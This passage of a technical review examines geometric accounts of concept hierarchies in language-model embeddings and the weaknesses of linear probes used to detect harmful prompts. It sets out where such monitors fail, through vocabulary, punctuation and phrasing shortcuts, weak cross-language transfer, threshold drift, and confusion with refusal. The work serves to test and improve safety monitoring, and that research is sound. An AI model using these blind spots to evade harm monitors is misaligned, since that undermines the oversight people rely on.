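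The angles between unembeddings have the problem that Yao and colleagues raise about cosines: they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues address it with a *causal inner product*. They choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, are perpendicular. In practice they estimate these coordinates by whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding and rescales the rest so that they vary equally in every direction:

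g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Here γ(y) is the original unembedding of token y and g(y) is the whitened one.

The next step is to decide what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the text vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. Adding a vector v changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). For "dog" and "cat" this has to be zero, so all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. All other words must share a different value, which becomes zero with the right choice of origin. Park and colleagues then set the squared length of the animal vector equal to the value that the animal words share. With lengths fixed, one can add and subtract category vectors, and the main theorem follows:

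animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The difference between the mammal and animal vectors separates mammals from other animals, and the animal vector must not affect that distinction. If each category vector is the average of its words' vectors, the average mammal and the average animal have the same dot product with the animal vector, so their difference is perpendicular to it. The theorem also implies that the difference between organism and animal is perpendicular to the difference between animal and mammal, and that the difference between bird and mammal is perpendicular to the animal vector.

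The toy harm tree has this property because each edge has its own axis. For example, the step from fraud to pension theft runs along the pension axis, which is perpendicular to the fraud vector. The theorem is less strict than the toy construction, since it allows the steps to two siblings to meet at any angle. By Pythagoras, adding a perpendicular step makes a child's vector longer than its parent's, so length grows with specificity, as in order embeddings.

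A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a polytope whose corners are the category vectors. If the model can give the alternatives any mix of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, which for three alternatives is a triangle.

### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and embeddings with 2,048 dimensions. They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories in WordNet that contain at least 50 words from Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have nearly equal values.

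They then projected the other 30% of the members onto the vector, on a scale where theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out members' average dropped to about 0. The vector therefore captures category membership even for words that weren't used to fit it.

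The team also computed how adding the step between two broad categories to the text vector changes the log-odds. The table gives the average change and standard deviation across word pairs.

| Step added | Change between the two broad categories | Narrower pair | Change between the narrower pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
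| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the theory, but the spread is large. A change of 1.2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 3.3, so adding "animal" can noticeably favour one particular mammal over one particular reptile. The category vectors in this test were also computed from all the words, including those in the table. Because the change in log-odds is the same for every text, the result is arithmetic on the unembeddings and doesn't show how earlier layers use a hierarchy.

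The cosine between the parent vector and the step to its child was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and results on Meta's Llama-3-8B were similar. The near-zero cosines depended on whitening, and they moved away from 0 when the team only subtracted the average and kept the original angles.

### The objection from random categories

Near-perpendicular vectors are common in high dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this, together with whitening, makes the results trivial. The critics ran the original code on emotion words and on five meaningless categories, and the plots looked much like those for animals. One meaningless category starts with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", according to the word lists in *The Geometry of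 Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the critique. Joy words seemed unrelated to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Random, untrained unembeddings also gave similar plots.

The critique illustrates the argument with a made-up language of six tokens, a to f. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Now call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". Under the length rule of Park and colleagues, the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c. With token vectors of length 1, its dot product with the lant vector is 1/3 and its squared length is also 1/3, so

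blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

although the categories mean nothing. (The critique uses the sum of a, b and c instead, which gives −2, but its point survives with the average.)

Park conceded in a reply that the first version of the paper lacked baselines. He also pointed out that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference sadness − joy. The theorem's relation requires the second cosine to be 0, so it does not hold between these two emotions.

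Random high-dimensional vectors tend to be perpendicular to each other, but the theorem requires the parent to be perpendicular to the *step* from parent to child. If two category vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, the cosine between the first and the step from the first to the second is −0.71. High dimension alone therefore makes this relation fail, which explains why the cosines were far from 0 when Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category.

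The relation holds automatically when the child's words are a subset of the parent's, as in the blegg example. Park and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the unembeddings, which made the categories meaningless but still gave cosines near 0. They then removed the built-in overlap by choosing 70% of the words independently for parent and child. The shuffled cosines fell to about −0.2, while those for the real unembeddings stayed near 0.

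We can reproduce that −0.2 with the averages. Suppose the parent has N words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Averaging only 0.7N of them raises the parent's squared length from 1/N to about 1.43/N, while its dot product with the child stays at 1/N on average. The cosine is then about −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. This doesn't happen with real categories because their words share a component that outweighs what is specific to each word.

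So the critics are right about the first version of the evidence, but the later control does show an effect of meaning. That control is weaker evidence for a special geometry of hierarchy. If the parent's vector is the average of all its words and its children divide those words among them, the steps from the parent to the children, weighted by size, add up to zero. Their dot products with the parent, weighted the same way, must then average zero for any categories. The similarity between siblings is more convincing. Mammals and birds have similar vectors because they share the animal component, and shuffling removes this similarity.

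The polytopes provide little evidence by themselves, since any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle. Park responds that the theory also predicts that the words should lie at the corners. In Gemma, the words scatter around the corners.

The method also covers only single tokens and the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits with a linear map from a child concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later layer. The map works for multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent is "baseball player". The paper treats recovering or steering a parent as weaker evidence than an edit whose effects fit the wider hierarchy.

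### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Words in the same category might share a component simply because they appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, develop this into a theory. They measure how often words i and j occur together with

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of the pair occurring close together, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word. M is 0 if the words meet as often as chance predicts and can't exceed 2. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a method from 2013 for learning word vectors, approximately finds vectors whose dot products match M.

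Nava and Wyart counted words within 16 positions of each other on Wikipedia. On average, M fell by a factor of about 3.4 with each step in a WordNet tree, following 1.967·e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. The derivation assumes that M depends only on d, and it considers a tree in which every node above the bottom level has two children:

1. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged, so it leaves M unchanged too.
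2. Because of this symmetry, there are two types of principal component, the perpendicular directions that account for the variation among the vectors. A component either gives every word at the same level the same value, or contrasts the two branches below a single node, with opposite signs on the two sides and zeros elsewhere.
3. The size of a component is its eigenvalue. For the contrasts below one node, the eigenvalues come from a small matrix. The matrix for a shorter subtree is a corner of the matrix for a taller one, and the largest eigenvalue of a corner can't exceed that of the whole.
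4. The leading contrast high in the tree is therefore at least as large as the leading contrast below it. If M is positive, the largest component of all gives every word the same sign.

The toy harm tree has the right shape for a worked example. If its seven categories followed the curve fitted to Wikipedia, the components would be:

| Component | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | Nothing, since all categories have the same sign |
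| 2 | 2.71 | The fraud branch from the violence branch |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | The refund claim from the pension theft, and the threat from the attack |

The fifth component depends only on level and has an eigenvalue of 1.73, which is close enough to 1.80 that noise in real word counts can mix it with the third and fourth components.

This geometry orders categories by closeness but compresses the larger distances in the tree. Under the same curve, the squared distances between categories one, two, three and four steps apart are 2.8, 3.6, 3.8 and 3.9, whereas the construction with one axis per edge would give 1, 2, 3 and 4. A search for the nearest categories would still work, but noise could easily hide the difference between three steps and four. All the vectors have the same length in this idealised model, so length doesn't show which of two categories is more general.

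Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. For every k, they measured how much the space of the top k components overlaps with the space the theory predicts. The overlap was well above that of shuffled words, both for vectors computed from the Wikipedia counts and for Gemma-2B's unembeddings. This result held with and without whitening, so it is more robust than the perpendicular steps.

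They also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The steps were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, though not exactly, even without noise. The pattern therefore doesn't require a language model to develop a mechanism specifically for hierarchies.

The theory applies directly only to word2vec-type vectors. Gemma's unembeddings fit the theory, but the paper doesn't derive how training a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would produce them. The tests also leave out ambiguous words and give each category a single parent, so they don't cover a category with more than one, such as extortion. For another kind of taxonomy, the prediction depends on whether the branches match how people write. For example, two harms grouped together in a policy may rarely appear in the same texts.

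### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

Xiong's lattice hypothesis starts from attributes instead of category members. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute shrinks the region, so a more specific concept lies inside a more general one. Single half-spaces in flat space can almost never be nested, but these regions can, because concepts can share some boundaries and differ in others.

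A lattice is a partial order in which any two concepts have a most general concept below both and a most specific one above both. Xiong proves that the thresholded attributes generate a lattice, but any table of yes-or-no attributes generates one, even a random table. Evidence that a model encodes a hierarchy therefore has to come from how well the lattice matches a known hierarchy.

To test whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong first gives each concept a profile, which lists its average projection on every attribute direction, scaled to length 1. If a_m and b_m are the two profiles' values for attribute m, the score is

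Σ φ(b_m) σ(a_m) / Σ φ(b_m)

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and φ(x) = ln(1 + e^x). Attributes that are strong in B get more weight, and the score is high if A has them too. Suppose there are two attributes, deception and targeting savings, and fraud has the profile (1, 0) and pension theft (0.71, 0.71). The score for pension theft under fraud is 0.67, and for fraud under pension theft it is 0.62. The direction is right, but the margin is small. With profiles of length 1, σ never leaves the range from 0.27 to 0.73, so the score only makes sense relative to a threshold or to other scores.

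Xiong tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five subject areas of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition). GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled each concept. The vectors are activations from the last hidden layer, averaged over tokens and synonyms. The table gives the range of F1 scores, in percent, across models and subjects. The "average" baseline uses simple averages of the vectors.

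| Task | Attribute directions | Average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts have which attributes | 69.7–83.2 | 50.1–68.4 | 45.0–50.1 |
| Which concepts fall under which | 57.1–77.1 | 50.6–66.7 | 33.3–50.6 |

Attribute directions beat the average baseline in every case except inclusion for plants in Mistral-7B, where they scored 57.1 against the baseline's 60.5. Physical subjects generally gave better results than abstract ones. In Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, increasing size improved results most for abstract subjects. This may matter for harms, many of which are events or intentions.

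The method's intersections are less convincing. For horse and zebra, it returns terms such as "pony", "stallion" and "foal", none of which names an animal that is both a horse and a zebra. These terms are neighbours of the two concepts, so the operation behaves more like a similarity search than a logical "and". An intersection of fraud and violence would need to return extortion rather than more kinds of fraud.

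### Gromov hyperbolicity

One can also ask whether a set of vectors is tree-like without specifying the tree. Gromov hyperbolicity does this with four points at a time. For points a, b, c and d, it uses the three ways of splitting them into pairs:

d(a, b) + d(c, d)

d(a, c) + d(b, d)

d(a, d) + d(b, c)

The hyperbolicity δ of the four points is half the difference between the two largest sums. In a tree, these two sums are always equal, so δ is 0.

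Among the four leaves of the toy harm tree, the refund claim and the pension theft are 2 steps apart, as are the threat and the attack, so the distances in that pairing add up to 4. The other two pairings each add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so δ = ½(8 − 8) = 0. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2 and the diagonals add up to 2.83, so δ = ½(2.83 − 2) ≈ 0.41. Dividing δ by the largest distance, the diagonal, gives 0.29.

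In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report such a ratio for ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four token activations. This produced 818,904 measurements across prompts about mathematics, code, pronouns and truthfulness.

The reported values can't come from the formula in the paper. The triangle inequality limits δ divided by the largest distance to 0.5 in any space, and for straight-line distances the limit is 0.29, the value for the corners of a square. The reported medians reach 0.996. At best, the values can be compared within the study, and only if whatever the code computed still increases as distances become less tree-like.

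On that assumption, depth matters most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median was about 0.995 in the middle layers for every type of prompt and then fell to between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer. The other models also dropped at the end. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters changed the final value by only −0.03 in the base models and +0.04 in the mathematics models. Models of similar size differed far more, as these final-layer medians show:

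| Model | Mathematics | Code | Pronouns | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.418 | 0.448 | 0.445 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.549 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct | 0.474 | 0.438 | 0.484 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.624 |

Code is the least tree-like type of prompt for the base Qwen model and the most tree-like for the model specialised in code. Yang and colleagues found the same contrast in code that the two models wrote, and when they used cosine distances. But specialisation doesn't always make prompts more tree-like, since mathematics is less tree-like for the mathematics model than for the base model.

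Even a correctly computed low value would not establish a hierarchy. Four points at equal distances from each other have a δ of 0, and random high-dimensional vectors are nearly equidistant. Points on a line also have a δ of 0, so a pure severity scale would look perfectly tree-like. A single token very far from the others lowers the ratio too, because its distance mostly cancels across the three sums but increases the largest distance. Since the points are tokens within one prompt, a low value also doesn't show that the model arranges concepts in a taxonomy. It isn't evidence for hyperbolic space over flat space either, because vectors in flat space can have tree-like distances.

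### Which hierarchies flat vectors hold

The best-supported pattern for concepts is that similarity follows the taxonomy and broad branches account for more of the variation than narrow ones. This pattern appears in unembeddings, remains after comparison with shuffled words, and doesn't depend on whitening. The perpendicular steps are real but approximate, and they depend on the choice of coordinates.

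The evidence for hierarchy in activations is strongest for grammar, because Chen and colleagues recovered dependency trees from BERT with flat probes. Xiong's results show that activations also contain usable information about which concepts include which, though with many errors. None of the experiments described here used harm categories or showed that a model uses such a hierarchy to generate text.

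## What a successful harm probe does and does not show

Researchers have trained many probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and AUROCs above 0.99 are common. A probe can score that high by using information about harm in the activations, but also by picking up on vocabulary, punctuation, sentence form or whether the model is about to refuse. The same confounds can affect probes for severity or for a harm taxonomy.

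### Capacity and shuffled labels

A linear probe on an activation h with d entries has d weights, w, and one constant, b. To fit n examples exactly, it must solve n equations of the form w·h + b = y, with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1, a solution exists for any labels y, whether they are zeros and ones, severity grades or random numbers, barring coincidences such as two identical activations. The expert-labelled test set of Yin and colleagues has 988 examples, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. A probe fitted to the whole set could therefore reproduce every grade exactly, even if the grades had been shuffled.

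Yes-or-no labels are even easier to fit, because each score only has to be on the right side of a threshold. Even with 2(d + 1) examples, or 8,194 here, a linear probe can typically fit half of all possible labelings perfectly.

A probe should be judged only by its performance on new data. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on 450 prompts and activations with more than 3,000 entries. They call the fit to the training data uninformative at that size and report cross-validated scores for English instead.

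A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, used the same label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

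Two papers criticise the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task looks little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found much lower control-task accuracy with a randomly initialised model than with a trained one, so the score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe.

High selectivity also doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But random labels are unrelated to any property of the text, including its vocabulary. A probe that only detects the word "bomb" does well on real harm labels and badly on random ones, so it is also highly selective.

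A stricter control shuffles the labels but preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether a model's internal state leads to success on a task. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. A control probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn each position's success rate. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

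The equivalent for severity is to shuffle grades within each harm category. In the toy taxonomy, the fraud leaves have grades 1 and 3, and the violence leaves have grades 2 and 4. A probe that detects only the category could predict 2 for all fraud and 3 for all violence. Its predictions would correlate at 0.45 with the true grades, even though it couldn't distinguish a refund claim from a pension theft.

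### Vocabulary and other surface cues

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. On harmful prompts from two other datasets, probes trained on one source of harmful questions caught 10% to 43%, and probes trained on another source caught at most 15%. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

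To find out what the probes had learned, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar, and then reword these harmless versions. The table gives accuracy across three models and two datasets.

| Version of the prompt | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("How to make a bomb") | Harmful | 98.6–99.5% |
| Harmless content, same form ("How to make a bread") | Harmless | 20.6–36.5% |
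| Harmless content, reworded | Harmless | 82.7–100% |

The probes therefore flagged most of the harmless prompts until their phrasing changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" When the researchers asked the same models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on ordinary datasets, so they could use information that the probes had missed.

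These results don't show that the probes ranked prompts badly. The new harmful datasets contained only harmful prompts, so accuracy was the share of prompts that scored above a fixed threshold. If every score in a new dataset is lower, accuracy can fall sharply even when harmful prompts still score above harmless ones.

Differences between datasets can be even more trivial. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes that every prompt in AdvBench, a popular dataset of harmful prompts, ends with a full stop, while almost none in Alpaca, a popular dataset of harmless ones, end with punctuation. The last character alone separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. Balani and Panda got 0.688 on the same datasets using only prompt length. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a harm probe on a Mistral model beat prompt length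 by only 2.5 points.

Testing a probe on two harmless datasets can expose such cues. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer probe separated two harmless datasets with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. A middle-layer probe was better at separating harmful from harmless prompts (0.933), but it also separated the harmless datasets (0.792).

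### Sentence form

A sentence's form can affect its score more than its content does. A 2026 experiment on nine models used 20 sets of four sentences. One set contained requests for tutorials on making a bomb and making a candle, and a factual statement about each object. The experimenter scored all the sentences along a direction built from refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course".

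Partial η² is a factor's share of the variance that remains after excluding variance due to the other factors. It averaged 0.638 for whether a sentence was a request or a statement, and 0.083 for whether it was harmful.

The experiment tested one direction, derived from refusal, on activations averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. Averaging gives sentence form more weight than content, because swapping "bomb" for "candle" changes one word, while turning a request into a statement changes most of the words. The experimenter also built a second direction from the differences between harmful and neutral requests, and content mattered even less along it (0.006). However, this direction was a principal component, and principal component analysis usually subtracts the average difference first. If the experiment did so, it removed the shift from neutral to harmful that all the pairs shared.

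The result is a reason to check for confounds, but it isn't evidence that models lack a harm direction. Confounds matter for severity because datasets may phrase severe harms as requests for instructions and mild ones as opinions or questions.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Another problem is that, in models trained to refuse harmful requests, a harm probe may detect the coming refusal instead of the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed template text before the reply.

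One cluster contained harmful instructions that the model refused, and the other contained harmless instructions that it answered. Harmful instructions that the model wrongly answered lay nearer the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but nearer the answered cluster at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the models by adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to their activations. Either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

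This is good causal evidence that the models use a harmfulness signal distinct from refusal. It isn't evidence about severity, because the question had only two answers. A severity experiment would have to show that a small push produces the response to a mild harm and a larger push produces the response to a grave one.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar split in a multilingual model, where the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value. This low cosine is weaker evidence than steering, because unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default.

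Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the split on 15 models. Their method takes two models, A and B, and the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π_A be the AUROC with which A's harm score picks out the prompts that A refused, and let π_B be the same for B. They compute

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both scores measure only the prompt, and in the same way, they rank these prompts identically. Any gain for π_A is then an equal loss for π_B, so Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, Π is positive. Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. It was 0.45 when the score was the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal phrase.

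The reading at the end of the instruction is largely independent of refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found, but it is not robust. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 harmful and harmless prompts whose wording pointed to the opposite label. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from this reading, had a median AUROC of 0.62, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.75. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class reached 0.81, about the same as classifiers trained on ordinary sentence embeddings. The probes were clearly better only on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where their AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a comparable embedding classifier.

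Latent Guard detected more harmful prompts when it read the end of the prompt. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the model's own refusals, it caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals. But that reading tracks whether the model will refuse, so it is a poor check on a model that is going to comply.

### Harmless requests on the same topic

Most harm probes are trained on harmful requests and unrelated everyday instructions, which differ in topic as well as in harm. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 pairs of requests that were drafted by language models and passed a manual review. The requests in each pair share a topic and similar phrasing but differ in the action requested. For example, requests to analyse malware during an authorised investigation and to adapt it for an attack use much the same vocabulary.

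On broad data, difference-of-means directions from five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 pairs, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Thresholds chosen on the broad data still caught at least 94% of harmful requests, but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but a harmless request about one topic often outscored a harmful request about another. A severity ranking requires comparisons across topics, and a score that mixes topic with harm could place malware analysis above a mild fraud.

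When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs themselves, AUROCs on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but probes trained on the broader data hadn't learned it. A word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, which means word counts alone captured much of the distinction.

Probes differ in which harmless prompts they wrongly flag. The directions that flagged most of Schwarz's harmless requests flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues had found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on those prompts. A low false-alarm rate on one benchmark of hard harmless prompts is therefore limited reassurance.

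### Transfer to other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that harmfulness stays readable in languages where models often fail to refuse. Its AUROCs across 23 languages are mostly above 0.85. Balani and Panda argue that this conclusion depends on easy harmless examples. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations, once with AdvBench and Alpaca (easy) and once with XSTest (hard). These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

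| Language | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 0.999–1.000 | 0.964–0.993 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931–0.981 |
| Swahili, Telugu, Amharic | 0.977–0.998 | 0.561–0.791 |

The average loss between the easy and hard tests was 0.003 in English and 0.276 in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic. A second model showed the same pattern. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Telugu lost 0.208 and Vietnamese lost 0.019, though they scored about equally on a translation check. The number of tokens per word may account for part of the loss, but with only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate its effect from that of the amount of training data in each language.

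Claims about all languages are often tested on only a few suitable languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that an earlier claim of universality was based on 14 languages, of which only Yoruba was unambiguously low-resource.

### Transfer to related models

Developers often release several models trained from the same base. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

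A calculation shows why a rotation of that size can do so little damage. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d′ spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes form two equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30°. An AUROC of 0.92 would fall only to about 0.89. The transferred probes did better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation in the reasoning models. Part of the rotation probably lay in directions that don't affect a probe's score.

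Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated about as much as the harm direction did.

Larger rotations can reduce detection. Llorente-Saguer found a 73° rotation between the base and chat versions of Gemma-3. The transferred direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

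Directions also change between layers of the same model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) compared self-harm directions from different layers of four models. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of the network had only 0.14 to 0.38. The most common false alarms included mental health advocacy and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which use the vocabulary of self-harm with a different meaning.

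A probe's threshold may not transfer to new prompts even when its ranking does. Tsatsos tested the base-model probes on an independent set of prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in the new set. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20.

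How Tsatsos split the data also matters. He held out whole types of XSTest prompt, together with their unsafe counterparts, and the base models' AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. Balani and Panda reached 0.997 in English with ordinary cross-validation, which can put similar prompts in both the training and test sets. The models and token positions also differed, so the split may explain only part of the gap.

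### Harm signals across 12 models

There is also solid evidence for a linear harm signal. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each. The average AUROC was 0.982. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from all prompts and tested the directions on datasets not used to fit them. On two such datasets of harmful prompts, the average AUROC was about 0.96 against ordinary instructions and at least 0.975 against XSTest's safe prompts. Random directions and a measure of text predictability both scored below 0.78.

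The signal also doesn't depend on refusal. Four of the models were chat models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and their AUROCs were within 0.003 of the originals'.

These controls show that punctuation and refusal don't fully explain the probe's success, but vocabulary still might. In Schwarz's adaptation of the method, a word-count classifier trained on the same two datasets scored 0.976 on broad data but only 0.535 on the matched pairs, while the activation directions stayed above 0.70. The activations therefore seem to carry some transferable information about harm beyond word counts, though far less than the broad scores suggest.

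The experiment also found more than one harm direction. In the four chat models, taking the largest value of each activation entry over the tokens gave one direction, and using the last token of the prompt gave another, about 73° away. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of extracting activations, which need not be the feature the model computes with.

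### Controls for claims about severity and hierarchy

A claim that activations encode severity or a harm hierarchy should pass these checks:

- Hold out whole datasets, prompt templates and harm categories, and keep all versions of the same request on one side of the split.
- For severity, retrain the probe after shuffling grades within each category. For hierarchy, assign categories to random parents while keeping the branch sizes.
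- Train text-only classifiers on the same examples, using length, punctuation, word counts and sentence embeddings.
- Include pairs with the same topic and sentence form but different grades, as well as harmless requests that sound severe.
- Check that scores don't simply follow the model's refusals, for instance by repeating the test on a version without the refusal direction.
- Measure the ranking among harmful texts alone, and report errors for each grade, since the most severe grades often have few examples.
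- Repeat the test with other layers, token positions, models and languages, and recheck any threshold.
- Steer along the proposed severity direction and check that the response changes in severity but not in the kind of harm it addresses.

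## Whether harm categories form a hierarchy in activations

To look for a hierarchy, researchers need at least one vector per harm category, so they can check whether related categories have similar vectors. A single probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones doesn't show how fraud relates to violence. Studies that computed a vector for each category found that all the categories have a lot in common, with little sign of a taxonomy, though some of what they have in common comes from the method.

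### One probe for each of 55 harms

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 harm subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to separate 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless Alpaca prompts, which were the same for every probe. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the team repeated most of the work on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The probes used the output of each layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

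The probes' average accuracy on test data was about 0.90 in Llama and 0.89 in Qwen. The team then combined the 55 probes into one detector that flags a prompt if any probe does. They tested it on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school maths problems. In Llama, accuracy fell to 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Most of the errors were harmful prompts that the probes missed in the first and last layers, and Qwen's probes missed even more.

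Shah and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors to find out how many directions the probes span. This method finds perpendicular directions that capture as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, or energy. In Llama, one direction captured at least 95% of the energy in every layer except the second-to-last. One direction also dominated in Qwen, though less strongly.

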